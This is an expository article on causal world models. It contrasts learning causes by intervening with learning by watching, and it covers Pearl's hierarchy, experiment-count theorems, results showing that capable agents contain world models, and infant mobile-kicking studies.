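# Causal World Models: Learning by Interaction and Learning by Observation

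## What does it mean to learn a causal model by acting?

A causal world model is an internal model that a person, animal or machine can use to predict both what usually follows what and what will happen if something in a situation is changed from outside. It combines a world model, which predicts how a situation will develop and is used for planning, with a causal model, which represents which variables change when a given variable is changed from outside. Developmental psychologists study how children acquire such models, philosophers ask what makes a relation causal, statisticians and computer scientists work out which data can establish a causal relation, and engineers try to build machines that learn such models. Researchers in all these fields disagree about how much of a causal model a learner must get by acting on things and how much it can get by watching.

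### A box with two levers

A closed box has a lever on the left, a lever on the right, and two figures, a duck and a frog, that can pop up through the lid. When a demonstrator presses both levers together, both figures pop up, and when she lets go, both drop. She does this twenty times. Someone who has watched can now predict that when the left lever goes down, the duck and the frog will appear. A purely predictive model of the box contains only predictions like this, and they will be right every time as long as the demonstrator keeps working the box in the same way.

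It doesn't show, though, what the left lever does on its own. The duck might depend on the left lever, the right lever, either one, or both together. The same four possibilities hold for the frog, so if we ignore any link between the figures themselves, there are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to wire the box, and all sixteen fit the twenty presses equally well. The watcher then presses the left lever alone. The duck rises and the frog stays down, which fits only four of the wirings. When she presses the right lever alone, the frog rises and the duck stays down, which leaves only the wiring that connects the left lever to the duck and the right lever to the frog.

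Those two arrows, together with the four things they connect, are a causal model of the box. The things are variables, meaning factors that can take more than one value (a lever is up or down), and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. *The development of human causal learning and reasoning* (Goddu and Gopnik, 2024), a review of the psychological evidence, defines a causal relation as one in which changing the value of one variable changes the value of another. Knowing these relations lets people predict events nobody has yet seen. For example, if someone wedges the left lever so that it cannot move, the demonstrator's usual two-handed press will bring up only the frog, which nobody could have predicted from the twenty presses alone.

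### Seeing and setting

An intervention, usually written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. A second box shows why the notation is necessary. Once a minute, a hidden clockwork inside it either fires or does not, with equal chance. When it fires, it pulls the left lever down and lifts the duck. The lever itself controls nothing. Anyone who watches will see the duck up whenever the lever is down, so P(duck up | lever down) = 1. Anyone who pushes the lever down by hand will find the duck up half the time, as often as without the push, so P(duck up | do(lever down)) = ½. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses a standard example with the same causal structure. Air pressure drives both the barometer and the storm, so the reading predicts the storm, but turning the needle by hand does not affect the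 weather.

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop this notation, represents each mechanism by its own equation. Let C = 1 when the clockwork fires, L = 1 when the lever is down and D = 1 when the duck is up. In the second box, L = C and D = C. Pushing the lever down is an intervention that replaces L = C with L = 1 and leaves D = C unchanged, so the duck still follows the clockwork. In a diagram, the intervention removes every arrow that points into the lever and keeps all the others. In the first box, the duck's equation is D = L, so setting L = 1 raises the duck.

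In both boxes, confounding prevents a learner from telling the effects of different causes apart. Two possible causes may vary together, like the two levers under the demonstrator's hands, or a hidden cause may drive both events, as the clockwork does. Observational data are records of events in which the learner set nothing. Interventional data are records of what followed when someone, either the learner or another agent, set a variable.

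In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie arrange causal questions on three levels, which they call seeing, doing and imagining. A seeing question is "If the lever is down, how likely is the duck to be up?" A doing question is "If I push the lever down, will the duck come up?" An imagining question is "The duck came up after I pressed both levers, but would it have come up if I had left the right one alone?" Data from one level is generally not enough to answer questions on the level above. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) treats this limit formally. Pearl and Mackenzie give the example of a shop that wants to know how doubling the price of toothpaste would affect its sales of floss. Its records include days when toothpaste cost twice as much, but on those days there may have been a shortage and every rival may have raised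 its price too. The shop can still sometimes get its answer without an experiment, if it has a good causal model of its customers and data on market conditions. So observation can answer a question about doing if some causal knowledge is already available. Pearl and Mackenzie suppose that babies get much of their causal knowledge by experiment, which is an empirical claim that the mathematics does not settle.

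### What counts as an intervention

According to the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation, X causes Y if and only if an intervention that changes X would change Y. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with smokers' yellow fingers, which help predict lung cancer. Washing the fingers doesn't change the risk of cancer, but quitting smoking lowers it.

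Woodward sets strict conditions on what counts as an intervention. Suppose a child puts a hand on the left lever, and we want to know whether that lever works the duck. The hand alone must set the lever's position, with no clockwork also moving it. The hand must also affect the duck only through the lever, and not, for example, by knocking the lid and shaking the duck loose. Drug trials have the same problem when the act of taking a pill makes patients feel better. Whatever prompts the child to press must not also move the duck by a separate path. A child who presses only on hearing the clockwork whirr will see a duck after every press and learn nothing about the lever. Finally, the duck's other possible causes must stay as they were, so the child can't press the right lever at the same time.

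Acting is therefore different from intervening. The demonstrator with a hand on each lever acts freely and on purpose, but she does not intervene on the left lever in the relevant sense. A book that falls off a shelf onto the left lever may meet every condition for an intervention, even though no agent is involved. Scientists call such events natural experiments.

An older version of the theory gave agency a larger role. In 1993 the philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed that A causes B when bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. They held that we understand "bringing about" directly, from our own experience of doing one thing and thereby achieving another. If they were right, our idea of a cause would come from acting. The theory has difficulty with causes that nobody can manipulate. Friction between continental plates causes earthquakes,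 for example, but no one has the experience of pushing a plate. Menzies and Price answered that we extend the idea to cases that resemble ones we can manipulate, such as a seismologist's model. The encyclopedia objects that the model has to resemble the real plates in its causal workings, so the explanation relies on the notion it was meant to explain.

Woodward's version avoids this by leaving the agent out, but it is circular in another way, because a hand setting a lever is already a cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this circularity is harmless, because testing whether the lever controls the duck requires knowing something about how the hand affects the lever, but nothing about how the lever affects the duck. A learner can therefore learn from an experiment only if they already know, or take for granted, a little about what their own hand does.

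### Learning what pays

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that picks an action from what it has observed so far. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected total reward, r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + …, where s is the state of the environment and a is the action. Psychologists study the same kind of learning in animals. Goddu and Gopnik give the example of a dog that barks to be let out. If the dog barks at the door whether or not anyone is there, it has learned in a "model-free" way, by repeating what has worked before. A dog that barks only when a person is present has learned something about how actions and outcomes are related, and its learning is "model-based".

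Suppose the first box drops a raisin whenever the duck appears. An agent that starts at random may well settle on pressing both levers every time. That habit earns every raisin, so the reward will never correct it. If the rule changes so that the raisin comes only when the frog appears alone, the habit becomes useless, while an agent that has the two arrows can press the correct lever at once. In this sense, learning which actions are rewarded is narrower than learning how things work. Goddu and Gopnik count reinforcement learning as a form of causal understanding, unlike the association that makes a dog excited at the sound of a key. But they describe it as "first-personal", confined to the learner's own actions and driven by outcomes that matter to the learner. The two kinds of learning differ in degree. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out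 that acting well often requires a policy to capture some of the environment's workings implicitly, and a policy that had to win raisins under many different rules would presumably need the arrows in some form.

The term "world model" now has many meanings. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) reported that Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found a company that builds world models, has called the term a buzzword. By his definition, a world model lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), from World Labs, the company that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li founded, traces the phrase to Kenneth Craik's suggestion in 1943 that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality. It sorts today's systems by their output. A renderer would produce a convincing film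 of the duck popping up, a simulator would compute the positions of the rods and springs, and a planner would choose which lever to press.

The definition given at the outset, an internal model that predicts how a situation will develop and is used for foresight or planning, applies across these products. Within that definition, Zhu distinguishes passive predictive models, which learn regularities from observations, from action-conditioned models, which take the agent's action as an input. This distinction is more useful here. An action-conditioned model may still not be causal. If it is trained on records of the child who presses only when the clockwork whirrs, and those records omit the sound, it will predict a duck after every press.

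### Piaget and the infants

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget held that children build their knowledge by acting. *Genetic Epistemology* (Piaget, 1968) rejects the idea that knowledge is a passive copy of reality, because nobody could check the copy without knowing the original in some other way. For Piaget, knowing an object means acting on it and understanding how it can change. A child who lifts things learns that big ones usually, but not always, weigh more than small ones. Piaget thought that children also learn about their own actions. As a small boy, a friend of his who later became a mathematician counted ten pebbles in a row, then from the other end, then in a circle, and was astonished to get ten each time. He had learned something about ordering and counting, since he had put the pebbles in order himself.

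*The Construction of Reality in the Child* (Piaget, 1955), an earlier account of infancy, is more radical. The newborn, as Piaget describes it, does not separate the world from its own activity. Over about two years it constructs lasting objects, space, time and causes that work without its help. He cautions that this early practical intelligence aims at success, which fits the raisins rather well. Even a baby who tries something out to see what happens is after some practical result. Knowledge for its own sake comes later, with concepts and speech.

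Later research found that infants have knowledge before they can act with any skill. In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke (2023) argues that six systems of "core knowledge" emerge early in infancy and guide later learning. Infants can also detect some causal relations, such as one object setting another in motion by hitting it. These findings are hard to reconcile with Piaget's timetable, but they do not show that the knowledge is inborn, because even a four-month-old has had four months to learn by looking.

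It also doesn't make children's handling of objects pointless. Exploratory play, which means handling and trying out objects without any outside reward, got in the way of the early experiments on causal learning. Gopnik (2021), in *Causal Models and Cognitive Development*, recalls remarking that computers had one great advantage over children as subjects, in that they did not keep grabbing the blocks. Psychologists later studied the grabbing itself, including with a two-lever box much like the one above.

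### Three questions in one

The question of whether a learner must act to learn causes combines three questions that may have different answers: whether the learner needs interventional data, whether it must produce those data itself, and whether the interventions must be physical. The box treats them separately.

| What happens | Does anyone set a variable? | Does the learner set it? | Is it physical? |
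|---|---|---|---|
| A child watches the clockwork box run | no | no | – |
| A child presses the left lever alone | yes | yes | yes |
| A child watches her sister press the left lever alone | yes | no | yes |
| A player clicks on the left lever in a computer version | yes | yes | no |
| A program reads a log of the player's clicks | yes | no | no |

Some definitions of observational data don't separate who acted from whether the data contain interventions. *A Primer on Causal Analysis* (2018) calls data observational when the learning agent does not control the action it is trying to learn about. By that definition, the sister's press gives the watching child observational data, although it rules out exactly as many wirings as a press of her own. Under the definitions used here, the record is observational for the child because she only watches, but it is also interventional because it contains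 her sister's intervention. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) relies on this overlap. It argues that a learner can passively acquire a strategy of experimenting through a series of interventions do(X = x), then using the findings to reach a goal, from records of someone else carrying it out.

A given learner may not be able to use such records. Goddu and Gopnik describe a scale of causal learning, using a fruit tree as the example. At the first level, an animal expects fruit to fall only when it shakes the branch itself. At the second, it also expects this when another animal shakes the branch, and at the third, when the wind does. On their reading of the evidence, most animals have great trouble getting past the first level. *Towards intervention-centric causal reasoning in learning agents* (2020) makes a similar criticism of machines, whose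 main methods cover learning from their own actions and imitating others, but not learning from events that no agent caused, such as the wind shaking a branch. A learner's own press might also be more informative than its sister's, because the learner picks the press that would settle its own doubt and is better placed to know that no whirr from the clockwork prompted it.

Physical contact could matter because it gives the learner more information. A click and a push can set the same variable, but a learner who pushes also feels how stiff the lever is or how heavy the box is.

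An experiment that addresses one of these questions may not address the others. If children who play with the box do better than children who saw only the two-handed demonstration, the players had better data, but the result doesn't show whether they had to produce it themselves. To test that, the other children must see every press the players made.

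## What can acting reveal that watching cannot?

Probability theory lets us calculate exactly how much an intervention adds to what a learner has already seen. For example, a sealed case has two lights, X and Y, on its front. Each light is on half the time. In a long record, both lights are on in 45% of the entries, both are off in 45%, and they differ in 10%.

Three explanations fit this record. X may come on at random and cause Y to copy it nine times out of ten. Y may cause X in the same way. Or a hidden component, Z, may drive both lights while neither affects the other. If Z is on half the time and each light copies it about 94.7% of the time, the lights will agree in 90% of the entries, because 0.947² + 0.053² ≈ 0.9. Every further entry is equally likely under all three explanations, so a learner who starts out thinking them equally probable should still think so after a million entries.

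Now suppose each light has an override switch, and the learner uses it to turn X on. If X causes Y, then Y will be on with probability 0.9. If Y causes X, or Z causes both, the override only cuts X off from its usual cause, and Y will be on with probability 0.5, as before. Say the learner does this five times and Y is on every time. The probability of such a run is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590 if X causes Y, and 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.031 under each of the other explanations. With equal starting probabilities, Bayes' rule gives

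P(X causes Y | five successes) = 0.590 / (0.590 + 0.031 + 0.031) ≈ 0.90.

If Y had been on only three times out of five, the same calculation would give "X causes Y" a probability of about 0.10. "Y causes X" and "Z causes both" would each have a probability of about 0.45, and turning X on again could never distinguish them, because Y would be on with probability 0.5 under either one. The learner would have to set Y instead. X would then match Y with probability 0.9 if Y causes X, and with probability 0.5 if Z causes both.

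The learner would have learned nothing from five entries with both lights on if nobody had touched the switch. The entries look the same either way, so the learner also has to know that someone set X.

### Graphs that watching cannot separate

Researchers usually represent a causal structure as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of arrows in which no path leads back to its starting point. Each graph implies that certain variables are independent of each other, or become independent once some other variable is known. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent. Without further assumptions, no amount of observational data can distinguish them.

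In the chain A → B → C, for example, A and C vary together, but among records with the same value of B they are unrelated. The graphs A ← B ← C and A ← B → C produce the same pattern, so a watcher cannot tell the three apart. In the graph A → B ← C, A and C could be two switches that people flip independently, and B a lamp that lights if either switch is on. Across all records the switches are unrelated, but among records with the lamp lit, if one switch is off, the other must be on. None of the other three graphs produces this pattern, so here a watcher can work out the direction of both arrows without intervening.

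*N − 1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2004) sorts all 25 possible graphs of three variables into 11 classes, grouping together graphs that watching cannot tell apart. Only four classes contain a single graph: the one with no arrows, and the three in which two unconnected causes share an effect. All six graphs that connect every pair of variables fall into one class, so watching cannot reveal the direction of any of their arrows.

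Even these conclusions depend on two assumptions. The causal Markov assumption says that once we know a variable's direct causes, nothing except its own effects gives any more information about it. The faithfulness assumption says that independences in the data come from the structure of the causal graph, not from a coincidence such as two influences that exactly cancel. A perfect thermostat violates faithfulness. Cold weather cools the house, but the heating exactly offsets this, so the indoor temperature appears unrelated to the outdoor temperature.

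### What "almost always" means

Bareinboim and colleagues show that this limit extends well beyond small graphs. Their causal hierarchy theorem proves that, for almost every set of causal mechanisms, data from one of Pearl's three levels leave some questions at the next level unanswered. In particular, some other set of mechanisms would produce the same observational data but respond differently to an intervention.

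"Almost every" here means that exceptions exist, but the probability of picking one would be zero if someone chose the numbers in a causal model at random from any smooth distribution. In the same way, a dart can land exactly on a line with no width, but the probability that it will is zero.

The theorem shows that a learner with only observational data must get some causal knowledge from elsewhere, usually in the form of assumptions. It doesn't show that observation is useless, because it compares each model with every other possible model, and a learner who can rule out most of the alternatives in advance is in a much better position.

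*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) studies the step from doing to imagining, which means using the effects of actions to infer what would have happened under a different action. It proves that no assumption strong enough to justify this step in general can be verified statistically.

One of their examples also shows a limit on acting. A hidden coin toss decides each time whether a lamp will copy a switch or do the opposite, so the lamp is on half the time whatever anyone does with the switch. An experimenter could never distinguish this lamp from one that ignores the switch and follows the coin, however many times they pressed the switch. But with the same coin toss, setting the switch the other way would always have changed the outcome for the first lamp and never for the second.

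### How many experiments does it take?

Eberhardt and colleagues prove that if each experiment randomizes one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough to find the whole graph of N variables when N is greater than two, and that in the worst case no smaller number will do. Nine experiments are therefore enough for ten genes. By comparison, they calculate that randomizing one gene while holding all the others fixed, and repeating this for every pair of genes and every combination of fixed values, could take 295,245 experiments if each gene has three levels of activity.

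The learner needs fewer experiments when it combines acting with watching. Randomizing a variable shows which others it influences but hides what influences it, because randomizing cuts every arrow that leads into that variable. If the learner randomizes A and B does not respond, then either B causes A or the two are unconnected. An experiment that randomizes neither variable in a pair shows whether an arrow joins them, and an experiment that randomizes one of them shows which way the arrow points. The last variable needs no experiment of its own, because the experiments on the other variables show the directions of its arrows. With only two variables, every experiment randomizes one of the pair, so the learner may need two experiments. Choosing each experiment based on earlier results, a strategy that matters in studies of children's play, can save time on average but cannot reduce the number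 of experiments needed in the worst case.

Randomizing many variables at once takes far fewer experiments than randomizing them one at a time. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, show that log₂(N) + 1 experiments are then enough, and that in the worst case the learner needs them all. For example, eight variables can be labelled in binary from 000 to 111. In the first experiment the learner randomizes every variable whose label has 1 as its first digit, in the second those with 1 as their second digit, and in the third those with 1 as their third. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so for every pair there is an experiment that randomizes one variable and not the other. In a fourth experiment the learner randomizes nothing and finds out which pairs are connected. That makes four experiments instead of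 seven, and a thousand variables would take ten instead of 999. The learner needs more experiments if it can randomize only a few variables at once. With sixteen variables and at most four at a time, the paper's formula for this case gives seven experiments, compared with five if there is no limit and fifteen if the learner must randomize them one at a time.

These counts assume perfect data, no feedback loops and no hidden common causes like the component Z behind the two lights. Where hidden causes are possible, Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that N experiments on single variables would always be enough, or 2 log₂(N) experiments on many variables at once. This fits the two lights, where separating all three explanations took one experiment on X and another on Y.

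The counts also assume that the experimenter can set every variable, which a child or a robot rarely can. Annabi (2022), in *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Causal World Models*, notes that an agent's actions reach only some of the variables around it. Others may affect what it does but be beyond its control. Such an agent may never be able to tell all the possible structures apart by acting, and it will have to learn about the rest in some other way.

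### When watching is enough

Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) write in *Causal Inference* that causal inference requires assumptions beyond those needed to find associations. Several of these are often reasonable, and each can replace an experiment.

The simplest concerns time. If X always changes a second before Y does, Y cannot cause X. This rules out one of the three explanations for the lights, but a hidden component could still be driving both, X quickly and Y slowly. For example, a drop in air pressure makes a barometer fall before it brings a storm.

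Random noise can also reveal the direction of a cause. Suppose a machine rolls a die to get A, then tosses a coin and adds 0 or 1 to get B. B is always equally likely to be A or A + 1, so the uncertainty about B is the same for every value of A. But the uncertainty about A depends on B. If B is 1, A must have been 1, and if B is 7, A must have been 6, but if B is 4, A could have been 3 or 4. Someone who assumes that an effect equals its cause plus independent noise can therefore tell from the records alone that A causes B. This doesn't work if the relation is linear and all the noise follows a bell curve, because both directions then fit the data equally well. But Ibeling and Icard note that if the relations are linear, the noise does not follow a bell curve and there are no hidden common causes, observational data are enough to learn every model. The method fails by design in the example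 of the two lights, because their errors are perfectly symmetrical.

A watcher can also compare records from different places. Say a second case has the same mechanism, but whichever light is the cause comes on more often, and X is on 80% of the time. If X causes Y, Y should be on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. If Y causes X, Y would have to be on 87.5% of the time. The second record therefore separates two explanations that the first could not, without any intervention. The watcher must assume that only one thing differs between the cases. Hidden causes remain a problem, because a component that X always matches and Y matches nine times out of ten would also give 74%.

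If the watcher can see Z, the problem largely disappears. When Z causes both lights, comparing only those entries in which Z has the same value will show no connection between X and Y. More generally, if a set of recorded variables Z accounts for everything that X and Y have in common apart from X's own effect, then

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z),

where the sum runs over the values of Z. Everything on the right-hand side comes from observation. The causal knowledge lies in the decision that Z covers all the common causes, and the records themselves cannot confirm that.

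Finally, something other than the learner may set the variable. If a loose wire turns X on at random moments, or somebody else uses the override switch, a watcher who knows this can treat those events as experiments. Five successes will raise the probability that X causes Y to 0.90 no matter what turned X on, provided the learner knows that X was set from outside and that whatever caused that had no link to Y except through X.

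### When acting is not enough

The child who pressed the lever only when the clockwork whirred was acting without intervening, because her action depended on a hidden state that also affected the outcome. The resulting error can be large. Suppose the two lights, X and Y, both follow Z, which hums when it is on, and the learner turns X on when she hears the hum and off when she doesn't. Y will be on in 94.7% of the trials in which she turned X on and in only 5.3% of the others, although X has no effect on Y.

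She can fix this by setting X by coin toss. The toss has no connection with Z or any other hidden cause, including ones nobody has thought of. The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed randomizing treatments for this reason in the 1930s. When the coin sets X, Y is on half the time in either position, and the illusion disappears. Randomizing doesn't help, though, if flipping the switch also jolts Y, because the jolt will happen on coin-toss trials too.

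Partial randomization helps less if nobody records when it happened. Say the learner tosses the coin on a fraction σ of trials and follows the hum on the rest. If she looks only at the coin-toss trials, she finds Y on in 50% of the trials where X is on, which is the correct answer. If she pools all the trials, she gets about 86% when σ is 0.2 and about 72% when σ is 0.5. The error shrinks steadily as σ rises but doesn't vanish until she tosses the coin every time.

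*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell, 2026) applies the same idea to machines that learn a world model from recordings of other agents. The recordings don't show the agents' intentions. A traffic model, for instance, might treat one car's movement as the reason for the car beside it to accelerate, when both drivers were responding to a green light. The researchers mixed random actions into the recorded agents' behaviour, at a strength they also call σ, and tested the resulting models in three simulated tasks that required coordination. The models recovered the causal structure more accurately as σ rose. When the agents later behaved in deliberately disruptive ways, the added randomness reduced prediction errors by up to a factor of 100.

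Across 1,240 trained models, Ghosh and colleagues found that a more accurate causal graph made no difference to performance in new conditions when σ was held constant. Models without an explicit graph generally did as well as models with one when trained on the same data, although the graph helped when agents could see only part of the scene. In this setting, the variation in the data mattered more than the design of the learner. That variation came from other agents, and the learner only had to watch them. The method's mathematical guarantee holds only if the recorded history accounts for any link between the agents' actions and their hidden intentions.

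### What an adaptable agent must contain

Other researchers start from an agent's behaviour and work out what it must have learned to behave that way. The idea goes back at least to the "good regulator" theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. The "model" that the theorem guarantees might be a rule that takes the same action in every state. The theorem is therefore much weaker than the claim people often cite it to prove, which is that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of that system.

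Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent's choices can reveal the causal structure of its environment. In their setting, the agent's payoff depends on its decision and on variables in the environment. Someone intervenes on the environment and tells the agent what has changed, and the agent must then choose well without practising in the new conditions. Its regret, δ, is the difference between its expected payoff and the best possible one. If the agent has zero regret after every such change to every variable, and after every random mixture of changes, then its choices determine the complete causal graph, with all its probabilities, for every variable that affects the payoff. If its regret is small but not zero, its choices determine an approximate graph, which may lack some of the weaker arrows and whose probabilities have errors that grow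 in proportion to δ.

The two lights show how the proof works. An agent that can see neither light wins if it correctly bets whether Y is on. An experimenter announces that with probability q she will turn X on and leave Y alone, and that otherwise she will turn Y off. If p is the probability that Y is on when she turns X on, the overall probability that Y is on is q × p. A perfect agent bets on "off" when this is below ½ and on "on" when it is above. The experimenter raises q until the bet changes. If it changes at q ≈ 0.56, then p must be 0.5 / 0.56 ≈ 0.9. To find the probability that Y is on when she turns X off, she announces that with probability q she will turn X off and leave Y alone, and that otherwise she will turn Y on. She changes the alternative because Y is usually off when X is off, so if she turned Y off otherwise, the agent would bet on "off" at every q. This time the bet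 changes from "on" to "off" as q rises, again at q ≈ 0.56, so the probability is 1 − 0.5 / 0.56 ≈ 0.1. The two probabilities differ, so the experimenter has learned from the agent's bets alone that X influences Y. For longer causal chains, Richens and Everitt start with the variables that affect the payoff directly and work backwards.

The theorem holds for almost all tasks, in the same sense as before, provided that no single decision is best in every environment. It also requires that the agent's decision does not change the variables that determine its payoff. A bet or a diagnosis meets this condition, but pressing a lever to raise a duck does not, so the theorem does not cover the kind of action this subject is mostly about. Richens and Everitt expected the condition could be dropped. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), an overview of the field, cites a follow-up that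 extends the result to tasks in which the decision does affect those variables.

The theorem assumes part of what it proves, because an agent that knows the best response to every possible intervention must already know a great deal about what interventions do. But the conclusion goes further than the assumption. The agent's choices depend directly only on how its payoff responds, yet from those choices one can work out the causal relations among variables that the agent may never observe. The more serious limitation is that no real agent copes with every possible change to every variable. Richens and Everitt expect that agents that cope with fewer changes must still have learned part of the causal model, though they do not prove how much.

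Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that face new goals instead of new environments. They were responding in part to a view that the roboticist Rodney Brooks put forward in 1991, that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal one. In their setting, the environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see all of it, its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. The agent achieves each goal with at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible probability. Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to some other state. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query the agent's policy can work out an estimate of P whose error is at most

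√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an outcome with a probability of 0.9 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the estimate is accurate to within 0.14 if the agent can handle goals of 11 steps, and to within 0.045 if it can handle 101.

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a lever raises the duck nine times out of ten, and the agent must press it ten times. It can commit to raising the duck either at most r times or more than r times. When r is 8, the better choice is "more than 8", with a probability of about 0.74. When r is 9, the better choice is "at most 9", with a probability of about 0.65. The value of r at which a competent agent switches therefore shows roughly how reliable it takes the lever to be. Because the agent is competent, its estimate must be close to the lever's actual reliability. The argument doesn't work for agents that pursue only immediate results, and Richens and colleagues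 prove that such agents need no world model. To choose the best next press, an agent needs to know only which lever is better, not how good either is.

The researchers also tested the method on simulated agents in random environments with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the researchers still recovered fairly accurate models from them. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

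This theorem guarantees a predictive model, but not a fully causal one. If two lights change in the same time step, the model gives the probability of each combination after each action, but it may not show which light drives the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changes in the environment takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanging environment. They also point out that the theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains the information in the model. The agent may never use that information to plan, and we can't infer that the agent knows or understands anything in a richer sense.

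*General agents contain world models* left open what an agent must learn when it can see only part of its environment. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to that case. Another follow-up, *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), presents "selection theorems" for agents that make robust decisions under uncertainty. These theorems prove that any agent that performs well enough must have certain internal features.

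Both of the original theorems start from a finished policy, so they don't establish how the agent came to have its model. They apply whether it experimented, studied records of other people's experiments or had the knowledge built in by a programmer. The simulated agents in the 2025 tests, for example, learned from records of random actions. But Richens and Everitt stress that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined, however much it would gain from having one. An agent with only the original record of the two lights, and no further assumptions, would need luck to respond correctly when someone turned X on. If its training data also included enough labelled records of other people using both override switches, it could learn the correct response without touching the case.

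## Do infants have to handle objects to understand them?

The theorems on capable agents do not specify how an agent gets its model, and a human infant has few ways to get one at first. Babies can look around from birth, but most do not reach for things on purpose until they are four to six months old. Psychologists have used this gap to study what acting adds, by building devices that let young infants affect objects without grasping them. They have also shown infants events they could only watch, to find out how much infants understand before they can handle anything.

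### Kicking a mobile

The best-known of these devices is a ribbon that ties an infant's foot to a mobile. Carolyn Rovee-Collier was studying for her dissertation exams and wanted her six-week-old son to stop crying, so she used the silk belt of her dress to tie his foot to the mobile above him. Sen and Gredebäck (2021) recount in *Making the World Behave* that he kicked more when the belt connected him to the mobile and stopped when it didn't. In later experiments, two- and three-month-old infants doubled or tripled their rate of kicking within a few minutes. One reviewer called the data wonderful but refused to believe them because Piaget had said that babies could not do this.

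Piaget had seen his two-month-old son, Laurent, wave his arms, which were joined to toys above his crib, and he took the waving for joy. A moving mobile might excite a baby, who would then kick more and move it more, without learning anything about the ribbon. Experimenters can rule this out with a yoked design, in which one learner acts and a second receives the same events without acting. The psychologist John S. Watson compared two-month-olds whose head movements controlled a hanging toy with yoked infants whose movements had no effect on it. According to *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors is a cue for agency attribution in 10-month-olds*, the infants in control moved their heads more and began to smile and coo at the toy, while the yoked infants showed nothing comparable. Control itself therefore seems rewarding, although the infants may also have smiled because they took the responsive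 toy for a kind of social partner.

In *Meaning from movement and stillness*, Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023) tested the joy explanation in another way. They tracked the feet of 16 infants aged three to four months through four phases. First, the mobile hung still. Then an experimenter set it moving, taking care not to follow the baby's movements. Next, the researchers connected one foot to a sensor with ribbons, so that bigger kicks turned the mobile faster. Finally, they detached the ribbons and the mobile stopped.

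Foot movement fell by 34% in the second phase, when babies should have kicked more if the sight of a moving mobile made them kick. With the ribbons on, movement rose from about 6.4 metres in the first minute to 10.1 metres in each infant's most active minute. That comparison exaggerates the rise, because a baby's most active minute will exceed the first even if nothing has changed. But movement stayed at 10.3 metres a minute after the researchers took the ribbons off, which can't be explained by the choice of the most active minute. Sloan and colleagues conclude that the infants expected the mobile to respond and were trying to get it to move again. An ordinary theory of reward could also explain this, since animals often respond harder for a while when a reward stops coming. Growing restlessness may also have contributed, because every infant went through the phases in the same order.

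The infants' pauses may be as important as their kicks. With the ribbons on, they typically moved for about three seconds and then lay still for about two. A baby who kicked without stopping would see the mobile move all the time and could not rule out another cause. To learn what kicking does, the baby also has to see what happens when the foot is still. The infants may not pause on purpose. They also froze when the experimenter moved the mobile, so the pauses could simply be a reaction to a surprising sight that happens to help them learn. The infants also differed greatly in how fast they learned. One boy suddenly doubled his activity after about 95 seconds, while one girl was still slowly speeding up after six minutes.

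Many of the classic experiments took place in infants' homes. Tcaci Popescu, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) note in *6-Month-Old Infants' Sensitivity to Contingency in a Variant of the Mobile Paradigm* that the method seems less robust in the laboratory.

Infants can also learn from the effects of their eye movements. Jacquey, Baldassarre and colleagues (2019), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development*, describe an experiment in which infants of six and eight months made a picture appear in the middle of a screen by looking at a red disc at the side. They soon began to look towards the middle before the picture appeared. Bednarski, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025), in *Infants in Control*, caution that most research on links between infants' actions and their effects has measured how infants respond to the links and has neglected whether they can control what they do. Even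 so, an infant who can move only its eyes can produce some interventional data.

### What carries over to a new mobile

Infants learn something narrow from the ribbon. Goddu and Gopnik write that the baby has to learn the relation again if an experimenter ties the ribbon to the other foot or moves the baby to a slightly different setting, though the detailed findings are more mixed than this suggests.

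Sen and Gredebäck report that when experimenters switched the ribbon from one leg to the other, infants quickly learned to kick more with the newly attached leg and less with the old one. Younger infants are less precise. In studies that tied the ribbon to an arm, two-month-olds moved all four limbs more, three-month-olds moved both arms, and four-month-olds moved only the arm that worked the mobile.

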